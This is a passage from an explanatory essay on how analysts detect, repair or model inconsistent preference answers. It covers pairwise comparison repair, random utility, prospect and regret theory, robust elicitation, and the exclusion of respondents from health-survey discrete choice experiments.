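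The program could also spread the change over all three answers, making pay 1.1 times as important as interest, interest 1.65 times as important as the journey, and pay 1.8 times as important as the journey. These answers are perfectly consistent, so her table would pass the test. But they give the same weights she had before the repair, so the advice would be no better.

The way a program fits weights to the answers can matter as much as the repair. In an example from Saaty, someone calls A twice as important as B and five times as important as C, and B seven times as important as C. Minimising the squared errors in the ratios gives B the largest weight, 0.51 against 0.41 for A. Minimising the squared errors in their logarithms gives A the largest weight, 0.54 against 0.38 for B, which matches the person's statement that A is more important than B.

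### Rankings without ratios

Many interviews produce only choices between pairs, with no ratios. For these, niplav's least-change repair is the ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows, where each arrow stands for one preference. A program can check every possible ranking, but seven options have 5,040 rankings and ten have more than three million. Alternatively, it can find the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, remove them and fill in the missing arrows. niplav proves that this produces the same rankings.

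Nadia's choices between the three jobs leave three rankings tied, but further comparisons can break such a tie. Suppose someone prefers film A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, but also prefers D to A. These preferences form three cycles, and the preference for D over A is the only one in all three. Reversing it is therefore the only repair that changes just one answer, and it gives the order A, B, C, D.

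More options don't generally make a unique answer more likely. In an earlier post, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav counted the rankings tied for closest to each small set of arrows and found that the average rose with the number of options, reaching about 3.4 for four options. The counts included every possible pattern of arrows, many of which nobody would produce in an interview, so they may exaggerate the problem for real answers.

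Repair also has to fill gaps in a person's answers. A person with no view about any of four films has no arrows, so all 24 rankings are equally close to her answers, and any ranking the program picks adds six preferences she never stated. niplav asks whether adding a preference is a larger change than removing one, and a commenter suggests making one count 1.5 times as much as the other. The programmer has to choose a weight, and that choice can determine the ranking.

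### When a new statement contradicts old ones

The order of a person's answers might help to decide which one to keep when they conflict. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, study the case in which the newest statement has priority. For example, a streaming service believes that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic, and the biopic to a comedy. If she then says that she prefers the comedy to the arthouse film, the service has to rank the comedy above the arthouse film and decide where to rank the biopic.

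| Possible new order | Pairs reversed from the old order |
|---|---|
| Comedy, arthouse film, biopic | 2 |
| Biopic, comedy, arthouse film | 2 |
| Comedy, biopic, arthouse film | 3 |

The first two orders are equally close to the old one. They have only one ranking in common, the comedy before the arthouse film, and the third order shares it. So any set of statements of the form "she prefers this to that" that is true of both closest orders is also true of the third. Haret and Wallner prove that this problem arises for every measure of distance that meets four mild conditions, one of which is that reversing more pairs must count as a larger change.

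Getting a single order requires knowing which old comparisons the user holds more firmly. The service starts with her new statement and every old comparison that isn't part of a conflict. It then adds back the remaining comparisons between films that were next to each other in the old order, firmest first, and skips any that would create a cycle. If she feels more strongly about preferring the arthouse film to the biopic than about preferring the biopic to the comedy, the result is the first order in the table.

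Haret and Wallner also prove a converse. They set out four rules for revision:

- The new order must follow from the new statement together with comparisons from the old order.
- If the new statement contradicts itself, the old order stays as it was.
- Rewording a statement without changing its meaning makes no difference.
- If a further statement already agrees with the revised order, the result is the same as if the user had made both statements at once.

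Any procedure that always returns a single order and obeys these rules behaves as if it had ranked the old comparisons by how firmly the user holds them. A program that never asks her about this therefore uses a ranking that someone else supplied. An interviewer can ask Nadia which of her three choices she would be most reluctant to give up.

Giving priority to the newest answer makes sense when someone is correcting her own profile, but less sense on the last page of a long questionnaire, when she may be tired. Some elicitation programs instead reject an answer that conflicts strongly with earlier ones. This keeps the first answers, which may be the least considered. In the experiments with the unpleasant noise, people fitted their later prices to an arbitrary first one even though no program required it.

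### Is the answer wrong, or the model?

A program can also look for errors by sorting answers into groups that don't conflict, each as large as possible. *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) applies this to a program that learns how someone weighs a pizza's flavour against its price. Each answer rules out some possible weights, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct ones unless the program is designed to tolerate some error.

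In one of Adam and Destercke's examples, the program assumed fixed weights for flavour and price, but the imaginary customer's weights depended on which of the two scored lower. Her answers fell into two separate groups of about the same size. Adam and Destercke took this as a clear sign that the program had the wrong model, in which case correcting her answers would have been a mistake.

In another example, three of six answers were wrong. This time the groups overlapped, and Adam and Destercke found it hard to tell which answers to remove. Simply keeping the largest group would have kept at least one error, because that group contained four answers and only three of the six were right.

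### Do people prefer the repaired ranking?

Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether removing inconsistencies from people's answers produces results that they recognise as their own. Eighteen graduate students compared five compact cars in pairs. An algorithm then removed the intransitivities from their answers without consulting them and produced a new ranking. In a questionnaire, most of the students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Linares concluded that the effort of removing intransitivities may not be justified.

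Eighteen students and five cars are a small basis for a general conclusion. The experiment also tested automatic repair, whereas Saaty recommends asking people to reconsider. Linares suggested repeating the experiment with Saaty's method.

Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, tested interactive correction with 31 people. They first compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport for a weekend break. If a participant's consistency ratio was too high, the analyst asked whether they wanted to revise their most inconsistent answer, then the next, until the ratio fell below 0.10 or they declined to change anything more. The participant then saw three rankings, based on their original answers, an automatic repair and their own revisions, and chose the one that represented them best without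 knowing how the researchers calculated each. In a second task, participants judged which of five cities were closest to Portsmouth, so the researchers could compare the rankings with the true distances.

The published text mixes two sets of results. These are the ones that add up:

| | Original | Automatic repair | Own revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: ranking chosen as most representative (22 people) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
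| Cities: ranking chosen as most representative (18 people) | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Cities: ranking closest to the true distances (31 people) | 20 | 2 | 9 |

The first two rows leave out people who made no revisions. The travel choices split almost evenly. The cities result favours the revised rankings 13 to 5, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that interactive repair does not represent people better. With so few participants, it would be safer to say they couldn't tell whether it does.

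They also argue that reducing inconsistency is not worth the effort, because in the last row the original ranking was usually closest to the truth. But that row includes the 13 people who revised nothing in this task. If their original rankings counted as closest by default, then among the 18 people who did revise, the original ranking was closest for only 7 and the revised ranking for 9. That would make the case against asking people to reconsider much weaker, although automatic repair did badly whether or not those 13 people are included.

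*Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* summarises several other experiments, which tested decision aids as a whole. In Huizingh and Vrolijk's experiment, people choosing a room to rent were more satisfied with the result of Saaty's method than with a random selection, which is a weak test. In a 1990 study by Keeney and colleagues, 80% of participants changed their initial ranking, mostly to agree with the ranking from multi-attribute utility theory. They may have learned something from the calculation or deferred to it. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out whether they were happier with the car, room or journey they ended up with.

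### Slip or opinion?

Repair is easiest to defend when the inconsistency comes from a slip. Someone who means that price is six times as important as style may enter one sixth instead of six, and Saaty notes that one such entry can make a whole table inconsistent. Comparion's help page *Inconsistency Ratio* calls clerical error the most common cause of inconsistency, though this is a software vendor's claim. It compares the ratio to body temperature, because a high reading shows that something is wrong but a normal one doesn't rule out a problem. On this view, a high ratio is a reason to look at the answers again, and the person who gave them is the best judge of whether she made a slip.

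A program that changes the answers itself can't distinguish a slip from an unusual opinion. Suppose Nadia has a sick child at home and really does care about the journey as much as pay. If the program changes her answer to make pay six times as important as the journey, it removes the most important fact about her situation and recommends the bank. The ratio is now zero, so the output looks more reliable. Unless the program keeps the original table, nobody can see that it replaced her opinion.

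Asking also has drawbacks, because a person with 28 comparisons to review may agree to whatever value the screen suggests, especially if the program won't continue until the consistency ratio falls below 0.10. The analyst can reduce this pressure by pointing out the conflict without suggesting a value, and by letting the person keep her answers. If Nadia stands by all three of hers, the analyst can still use the unrepaired weights, which put the hospital first, and tell her that changing one answer to fit the other two would put the bank first in two of the three possible cases.

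## How can inconsistent answers be modelled without repairing them?

An analyst who leaves Nadia's answers as they are must still use them to make a prediction for the recruiter and give Nadia advice. Several kinds of model can accommodate conflicting answers without changing them. Some answers still count as errors under each model, so choosing a model partly means deciding which ones.

### A stable utility plus noise

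Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles twice choose the same way about 75% to 85% of the time. A *random utility* model treats the changed answers as noise. It assumes that a person has a fixed score for each option, that inattention, mood or a misread question adds a random error to each score when she answers, and that she picks the option with the higher total.

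If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with a standard spread, the chance that she chooses option i over option j is

P(i over j) = e^V(i) / (e^V(i) + e^V(j)),

where V(i) is the fixed score of option i. This is the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Someone who repeats her choices 80% of the time picks the higher-scoring option about 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80.

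Chen and Liu use expected utility as the fixed score for gambles. They look for the utility function and noise level that together make the observed answers most probable. The method still works when someone gives two different answers to the same question, because these only raise the estimate of the noise.

But the model also treats violations of independence as noise. Although noise can make someone's choices erratic, it can't make a person who usually chooses A over B in Allais's problem usually choose D over C. The model is therefore wrong about anyone whose answers mostly follow Allais's pattern.

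Cycles are even harder to fit with a model that gives each option a single score. Suppose a man chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. Under such a model, the first two rates imply that he should choose A over C 84% of the time, but he does so only 30% of the time. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each option wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, which is half overall, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, although anyone who knew about the cycle could predict his choices correctly 70% of the time. For this reason, some methods for training language models don't give each option a single score.

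### Telling noise from a pattern

The simplest check is to repeat the questions, with others in between so that the man doesn't just remember his answers. Suppose he faces each of the three pairs 20 times and makes the choice that fits the cycle 14 times for each pair, or 42 times out of 60 in total. Random choices would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time, so his cycle is probably more than noise.

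In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used repeated choices to test transitivity. He offered people a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize fell slightly at each step. The difference in chances was hard to see between neighbouring gambles, so people could be drawn to the larger prize, but it was obvious between gambles far apart. Under his test, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should choose A over C at least half the time. Some of his participants failed this test, as does the man with the 70% cycle.

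Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person can fail this test without ever having a cyclic preference. Her ranking may be transitive on every occasion but change between occasions. Suppose Nadia is equally often in each of three moods:

| Mood | Best job | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about money | Bank | Hospital | University |
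| Bored | Hospital | University | Bank |
| Tired of travelling | University | Bank | Hospital |

She chooses the bank over the hospital, the hospital over the university, and the university over the bank, each in two moods out of three. These majority choices form a cycle, although she has a clear ranking in every mood.

Moods can't explain every cycle, however. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so for any mixture of rankings

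P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The man's three rates add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. But with only 20 answers for each pair, a total of 2.1 could easily arise by chance when the true total is 2. The analyst would need about 170 answers for each pair before 2.1 counted as significant by the usual standard, and few people would answer 510 questions about three gambles.

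Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the results were compatible with transitive preferences. An interviewer who sees a repeated cycle should therefore ask whether something changed between sittings before concluding that the person's preferences are cyclic. The finding doesn't prove that people always have a ranking in mind, because a mixture of rankings is compatible with a wide range of answers.

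Another check is to change the question format, since noise doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a polluted-beach problem similar to the road-safety one. When asked to choose, 48% of 104 people took a full clean-up over a cheaper partial one, but only 12% of another 170 favoured it in a matching task. Independent errors would not shift one group's answers so far in one direction.

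### Prospect theory

If answers depart from expected utility theory in a regular way, the analyst can use a theory that predicts the departure. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and do not take probabilities at face value. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, list the formulas that researchers have fitted to people's choices. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value of an outcome x is

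v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses,

so a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, scores w(p) × v(x).

The theory can explain the woman who gave up her sure weekend away for a chance of a week once a raffle made both uncertain. Here is the same problem with money:

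| Gamble | Weight | Value of the prize | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 for certain | 1 | 151.3 | 151.3 |
| 80% chance of €400 | 0.607 | 194.9 | 118.4 |
| 25% chance of €300 | 0.291 | 151.3 | 44.0 |
| 20% chance of €400 | 0.261 | 194.9 | 50.8 |

Suppose a respondent prefers a sure €300 to an 80% chance of €400, but prefers a 20% chance of €400 to a 25% chance of €300. These choices are inconsistent under expected utility theory. Prospect theory can explain them through the weights she gives to probabilities, because going from certainty to 80% reduces the weight much more than going from 25% to 20%.

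Allais's gambles need one more step, because gamble B has two possible prizes. It gives a 99% chance of at least 100 million francs and a 10% chance of 500 million, so the weight on 100 million is w(0.99) − w(0.10). Choosing A over B then requires

v(100) > w(0.10)v(500) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]v(100),

which holds if 500 million is worth less than 1.47 times as much as 100 million. Choosing D over C requires it to be worth more than 1.05 times as much. Anyone whose ratio lies between these limits makes Allais's choices. Under expected utility theory the ratio would have to be both below and above 1.1.

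However, an exponent of 0.88 makes 500 million worth 4.1 times as much as 100 million. The published figures therefore predict that people choose B, and someone who makes Allais's choices must have a much flatter value function. The exponent for gains also varies between studies, from 0.37 to 0.89 in Zhang and colleagues' list. A prize ten times as large is worth 2.3 times as much at 0.37 and 7.8 times as much at 0.89.

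Prospect theory still cannot represent cyclic preferences, because it gives every gamble a single score. An analyst who uses it has to treat a lasting cycle as an error or look for another theory.

### Regret theory

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed such a theory in 1982. In *regret theory*, a person compares what she gets from one gamble with what the other would have paid in the same circumstances. The lung-cancer patient had this worry when she wondered whether she would find out what the other treatment would have brought.

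In this example, someone draws one of three balls, each equally likely.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €30 | €20 | €10 |
| B | €20 | €10 | €30 |
| C | €10 | €30 | €20 |

All three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances, so they get equal scores under both expected utility theory and prospect theory. Regret theory compares them ball by ball. A person prefers B to A if

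p₁Q(b₁ − a₁) + p₂Q(b₂ − a₂) + p₃Q(b₃ − a₃) > 0,

where p is the chance of each ball, and a and b are what the gambles are worth to her if it is drawn. Q measures how much a difference matters, and negative differences count against B. In regret theory, Q grows faster than the difference itself, because one large disappointment hurts more than two of half the size.

Suppose that €1 is worth one unit to her and that Q squares the difference but keeps its sign. B pays €10 less than A on red and on white, and €20 more on blue. The sum is (−100 − 100 + 400)/3, or about 67, so she prefers B to A. She likewise prefers C to B, and A to C. These preferences form a cycle, and she makes each choice to avoid missing out on €20.

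Nadia's cycle needs the opposite assumption. If the analyst puts her three criteria in place of the three balls, the bank scores 50 points more than the hospital on pay, 50 more on the journey and 100 less on interesting work. She chooses the bank, so the two small advantages must together outweigh the large one. A function that grows more slowly than the difference, such as the square root, gives this result, because 7.1 + 7.1 is more than 10.

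Loomes and Sugden argued that it can be rational to act on regret and to have the cyclic preferences that result. Gustafsson's money pump would still work on someone with those preferences. Some choices also still count as errors under regret theory. The preferences of someone who dislikes large regrets should cycle in only one direction, and she should never choose a gamble that pays less whichever ball comes up. Regret theory doesn't explain why she might answer the same question differently the next day, so the analyst has to add noise to it too.

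### No ranking at all

Suppose Nadia picks the bank on Monday and the hospital on Thursday. A random utility model counts one of these choices as a slip. The analyst could instead conclude that she has no ranking of the two jobs. He then keeps a set of utility functions and ranks x at least as high as y only if

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set.

Nadia's earlier interview, which left the weight on pay between 40% and 50%, defines such a set of functions. They all rank the university last, but some rank the bank above the hospital and others do the reverse, so the analyst records no preference between those two. Monday's choice doesn't contradict Thursday's, because neither expressed a ranking.

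Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. They accept that if answers varied only at random, an analyst could reasonably assume a complete ranking and add noise. But answers also change systematically with the format, as in the polluted beach example, which they take as evidence that people often have no clear preference.

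An interviewer can also test directly whether someone is unable to compare two options. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer to infer this if she would pay a small price to postpone the decision, since an indifferent person would have no reason to pay.

Some methods treat gaps in a ranking as part of the preference, even when the analyst has all the information he wants. In a simplified example from Cailloux and Destercke, x ranks at least as high as y if it does as well on at least two of three criteria and isn't two or more steps behind on any of them. This rule removes Nadia's circle if the best job on each criterion gets 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The bank beats the hospital on two criteria but is two steps behind on interesting work, and the other two comparisons fail in the same way, so no job ranks above any other.

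A model that records no preference loses information. If Nadia would choose the bank over the hospital nine times out of ten, the recruiter needs to know that, and the model omits it. A set of utility functions also can't represent a firm cycle, because the set would be empty.

### Software that survives a wrong answer

A strict elicitation program builds its set of utility functions by removing every function that disagrees with an answer. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that the answers are consistent, which guarantees that some functions remain, but they acknowledge that real answers may be inconsistent.

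A single mistake can do lasting damage to such a program. In *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, Adam and Destercke imagine a customer who gives flavour a weight of 0.9 and price a weight of 0.1.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Price (10 is cheapest) | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 5.4 |

She is distracted and picks fish over duck. This answer fits only if flavour's weight is at most two thirds, so the program removes every larger weight, including her true one. No later answer can restore it. Under the remaining weights, the best sandwich is always ham or cheese, so the program will never recommend the duck again.

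The program may also fail to detect the customer's mistake. The strict procedure that Adam and Destercke describe chooses each question so that some weights remain whichever answer she gives. The set of weights therefore never becomes empty, so no contradiction arises that would reveal the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to allow for errors. They apply them to prospect theory, but the sandwiches show how each works.

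| Where the error comes from | What the program allows | What would keep the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| She misjudges how good the options are | Answers may favour the worse option, up to a limit on the total shortfall in score | A limit of at least 1.4 points, the gap between duck and fish |
| She misreads the options | Each grade may look higher or lower than it is, up to a limit | A limit of at least 0.7 points |
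| She gives the wrong answer | A fixed share of the answers may be wrong | One error in ten, if the other nine answers are right |

These limits are *error budgets*. If the budget is too small, the program can still exclude the customer's true preferences, and if it is too large, the answers rule out very little. The analyst has to set the budget before knowing how careful the customer is.

Adam and Destercke avoid a fixed budget by attaching a degree of confidence to each answer, set by either the customer or the analyst. If the customer prefers fish to duck with confidence 0.7, the weights inconsistent with that answer keep a *possibility* of 0.3 instead of dropping to 0. If she then says, with confidence 0.9, that she prefers duck to ham, which requires a flavour weight of at least 0.7, the program gives each weight the smaller of its two possibilities.

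| Weight on flavour | Possibility given "fish over duck" | Possibility given "duck over ham" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Above 0.70 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Her true weight of 0.9 is now among the most plausible. The highest possibility is 0.3, but it would be 1 if some weight fitted both answers. The program reports the difference, 0.7, as its measure of inconsistency. A program that uses probabilities would rescale them to add up to 1 after each answer, which hides the conflict.

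An analyst can tell from a high measure that something is wrong, but not whether the customer made a mistake or, as with the pizza customer, the program assumed the wrong kind of preference.

### When the analyst has the wrong theory

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the person makes no mistake. They simulate someone who follows prospect theory and chooses between a sure gain of €100 and a gamble with a 60% chance of losing €1,500 and a 40% chance of gaining €2,500. She treats the 40% chance as if it were 44% and the 60% chance as if it were 59%.

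| Probabilities used | Score of the gamble | Score of the sure €1 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own weights | 0.0238 | 0.0192 |
| The stated probabilities | 0.0140 | 0.0192 |

If a woman accepts a gamble, an analyst who assumes expected utility theory concludes that her utility function must favour the gamble at the stated probabilities. He therefore rules out the function that actually describes how she values money, because that function doesn't favour the gamble at those probabilities. Her answer was right, but it misled him because he assumed that she takes probabilities at face value.

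In a longer simulation, Zhang and colleagues used expected utility theory to question a respondent who followed prospect theory. After 40 questions, her true value function fell outside the set. By 50, the method overstated how much cash she would require to accept a risky investment. Asking more questions didn't help, because each answer made the analyst more certain of a false conclusion. Raising the error budget might have kept the true function in the set, but the analyst would then have recorded her attitude to probability as carelessness.

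These respondents were computer programs that followed prospect theory exactly, so the simulations can't show how often analysts make this mistake with real people. The results still give analysts a reason to try a different theory before correcting answers that all deviate in the same direction.

### Does a flexible model fit anything?

An analyst who can keep changing theories can eventually fit any set of answers. At the extreme, a model can have a separate probability for every pair of options. For ten options it needs 45 numbers and reproduces any cycle perfectly, but it can't predict the answer for a pair the analyst hasn't asked about. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only nine numbers, the gaps between the ten scores, and predicts all 45 pairs, so the answers can prove it wrong.

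Answers can contradict the richer theories too. A person can choose from the three pairs of coloured-ball gambles in eight ways, of which six follow a ranking and two form cycles. Regret theory predicts one of the cycles. An analyst who chose Q after seeing the answers could also fit the other cycle, but none of the rankings, unless his Q made the person indifferent between all three gambles. Prospect theory fits Allais's choices only if the value of the larger prize falls within a certain range, which the analyst can check with further questions.

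The best protection against overfitting is to test the model on answers that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Zhang and colleagues did this with simulated respondents. Their flexible method, which doesn't assume a particular formula for the value function, correctly predicted up to 98% of new choices, but it needed more than 150 questions to do so, and the respondents never got tired or made mistakes. With a real person who answers 20 questions, a simpler model may predict better even if its theory is wrong, because 20 answers are too few to estimate a complicated one.

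Only some of these models can be used to give advice. A theory that explains Nadia's cycle doesn't settle which job she should take, but a set of utility functions can support a recommendation even where the functions disagree. Wu and colleagues choose the option whose worst score across the set is highest. Across Nadia's possible weights, the bank's score can fall to 50 but the hospital's never falls below 55, so under this rule she would choose the hospital. The rule is cautious, and she might reasonably prefer another.

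Prospect theory separates how much someone values an outcome from how she weights its probability, so an analyst can keep her values and replace her weights with the stated probabilities. Health researchers have corrected people's answers in a similar way. Replacing the simulated gambler's weights would change the advice from the gamble to the sure €1. That is an improvement if the extra weight she gives to a 40% chance is a misjudgement, but not if she would defend it. With a real client, the analyst could ask.

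## Should health surveys drop, correct or keep inconsistent answers?

Researchers who survey a thousand strangers about their health usually can't go back and ask what they meant, yet the answers help determine which treatments other people get. Health systems often compare treatments by the *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) they bring, calculated by multiplying each year of life by a weight for the person's state of health. The weight is 1 for full health, 0 for being dead, and negative for a state that people consider worse than being dead. According to *Behavioral Theories That Have Influenced the Way Health State Preferences Are Elicited*, QALYs are central to how the UK, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand appraise treatments. NICE, the British body that advises on which treatments to fund, recommends taking the weights from the public's preferences, as OHE's *New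 Paper in Value in Health* explains.

The same survey answer can give chronic pain a weight of 0.80 or 0.51, depending on how the researcher interprets it. Suppose a treatment costs €60,000 and gives ten years of full health to someone who would otherwise spend them in chronic pain. With a weight of 0.80, the treatment adds 10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2 QALYs, at €30,000 each. With a weight of 0.51, it adds 4.9 QALYs, at about €12,000 each. A health service that pays up to €20,000 per QALY would fund the treatment only at the lower weight. But the lower weight makes a drug that keeps people with chronic pain alive for ten more years less cost-effective, because those years count as 5.1 QALYs instead of 8.

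### Three ways to value a state of health

| Method | Sample question | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | You can live for 20 years in chronic pain, or have an operation that gives you 20 years of full health if it works and kills you at once if it fails. What chance of success would make the two equally good? | If she says 80%, chronic pain has a weight of 0.80. |
| Time trade-off | How many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a wheelchair? | If she says eight, life in a wheelchair has a weight of 8/10 = 0.80. |
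| Discrete choice experiment | Which is better, severe pain and no trouble walking, or slight pain and severe trouble walking? | Many such choices show how much pain matters compared with walking. |

The time trade-off needs a variation for states that a person considers worse than being dead. The interviewer offers ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state, and asks how many years of full health alone would be equally good. If the person says four, she would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the state's weight is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. A discrete choice experiment doesn't by itself place any state on the scale from dead to full health, so researchers have to rescale its results, for example with time trade-off answers.

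Each method can produce its own inconsistencies. In a discrete choice experiment, someone may choose a dominated option. In a time trade-off, they may value severe pain above slight pain, all else equal. The methods can also conflict. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) point out in *QALYs without bias?* that the standard gamble usually gives a state a higher weight than the time trade-off does, so the cost of a QALY can depend on which method the researcher used.

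### Deleting people who fail a test

Many researchers add a question with an obvious right answer to a discrete choice experiment. The question offers two treatments, one of which is better than the other in some respects and worse in none, and anyone who picks the worse one fails the test. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments from 2015 and found such a test in 28 of them. In 46% of those studies, the researchers excluded participants based on this test, sometimes in combination with other tests.

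Estimates of how many people fail vary. In the 14 studies behind Tervonen and colleagues' figures, 0% to 21% of participants chose the supposedly dominated option. Only one study exceeded 10%, and neither of its options was really dominant. *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments*, a Healthcare Economist blog post, gives a higher figure of about 10–20% and attributes it to *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019). Johnson and colleagues collected the results of up to six validity tests from health researchers. People most often failed the stability test, which checks whether they answer a repeated question the same way. Only three sets of results included a test of transitivity, and nobody failed it.

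Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argue in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* that deletion can remove valid preferences, leave an unrepresentative sample and reduce statistical power. The loss of power is often the smallest of these problems. If a researcher drops 10% of respondents and the rest answer no more carefully than those dropped, the margins of error grow by only about 5%. The other two problems are harder to detect because they can make the results look cleaner.

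Researchers can find out whether answers express valid preferences by listening to people as they choose. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) asked respondents to think aloud during a discrete choice experiment. The usual tests classified some people as irrational although their spoken reasons made sense. Some had chosen a seemingly worse option because they inferred something the question didn't mention, for example that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. Others seemed to consider only one feature, which researchers often take as a sign that someone is simplifying the task, but their comments showed that they cared a great deal about that feature.

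These respondents resemble Erna, who turned down the last apple out of politeness. But keeping their answers can also mislead researchers. If people choose an expensive test because they assume it is more accurate, a researcher who takes their choices at face value may conclude that they like paying more.

An experiment published by Genie and colleagues in 2026 shows how hard it can be to change what people imagine. Healthcare Economist reports that 54% of respondents chose a medical device that had risks and no benefits over having no device. Of these, 170 were randomly assigned to receive a message pointing this out, and 121 of them still chose a device. They may have believed that a real device would help in ways the survey left out. Deleting everyone who first chose the device would have removed more than half the sample, possibly including the people with the strongest preference for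 treatment. But the survey can't show what those people would think of a device they really believed was useless.

Tervonen and colleagues suggest that people who fail consistency tests may have more trouble with numbers or medical information than those who pass. Health services treat both groups, but if researchers delete the answers of those who fail, the preference weights will reflect only those who pass.

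### How many failures should a researcher expect?

Even attentive people sometimes choose the option they like less. In the random utility model, they do so 5% of the time when the better option scores 3 points more. About 50 out of 1,000 attentive people would then fail the test by chance. Their other answers would be as informative as anyone else's, and the model already allows for their mistakes.

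Tervonen and colleagues calculated this expected failure rate for 14 test questions and compared it with the actual rate. People failed less often than expected on seven questions, about as often as expected on five, and more often on two. This suggests that most of the failures needed no special explanation.

However, a failure rate below the expected one is reassuring only if the expected rate is low. If many people click at random, the model will estimate small differences between the options, which raises the expected rate. In one study, the expected rate was 49% even for the easiest possible question, so almost any result would have looked normal.

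### The case for excluding careless answers

Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it expresses no preference, so deleting her answers loses nothing. Keeping them adds noise and also pulls every strong preference towards an even split. Suppose 90% of people read the questions and choose treatment A over B 80% of the time, while the other 10% click at random. The survey will show 77% choosing A. A larger sample with the same share of random clickers won't correct this bias.

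A single dominance test is bad at finding respondents who click at random, because they pass it half the time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents click at random and the other 950 fail the test 5% of the time through noise.

| Rule for exclusion | Random clickers removed | Attentive people removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 25 | about 48 |
| Fails at least two of three tests | 25 | about 7 |

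With one dominance test, the researcher removes more attentive people than careless ones and still keeps half of the careless ones. Three tests do much better if attentive people's mistakes are independent, but the mistakes won't be independent if those people share a belief about the options, as the people who wanted the device did. Tervonen and colleagues suggest combining dominance tests with other information, such as how long someone took to finish the survey.

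Researchers can also look for conflicts between ordinary questions, using a method that Rezaei and Patterson (2015) developed in *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*. In a medical version of their example, a woman chooses strong pain relief with severe nausea over moderate relief with no nausea. Later she chooses weak relief with no nausea over strong relief with mild nausea. Neither answer is odd by itself, but the two conflict. Strong relief with mild nausea is better than the option she first chose, and weak relief with no nausea is worse than the one she first rejected. By transitivity, she should have chosen strong relief with mild nausea the second time.

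In three experiments, Rezaei and Patterson found that such conflicts were common, especially when the questions were more complex. Excluding the conflicting answers changed the estimated importance of the options' features and improved the model's fit. The better fit is weak evidence for exclusion, because deleting answers that don't match a pattern will usually make the rest match it more closely. The link with complexity suggests that some conflicts come from the questions, which the researcher could simplify.

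Ten of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed tested whether excluding respondents who gave inconsistent answers affected their model, and none found that it was sensitive to the exclusion. A researcher can check this by running the analysis with and without those respondents. If the results agree, she doesn't need to exclude anyone, and if they differ, she should report both.

In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) also recommend investigating a failed test as an unexpected answer rather than automatically deleting the person's data. They note that researchers have no agreed standard for how many failed tests make someone's data unacceptable. Extra questions can check whether people understood the task, but they lengthen the survey and may not explain how people simplified it. Researchers can also use a *latent class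 model*, which sorts respondents into groups with different patterns of choice. People who always choose the treatment with the lowest risk can then form their own group, without the researcher having to decide in advance how many such choices are too many.

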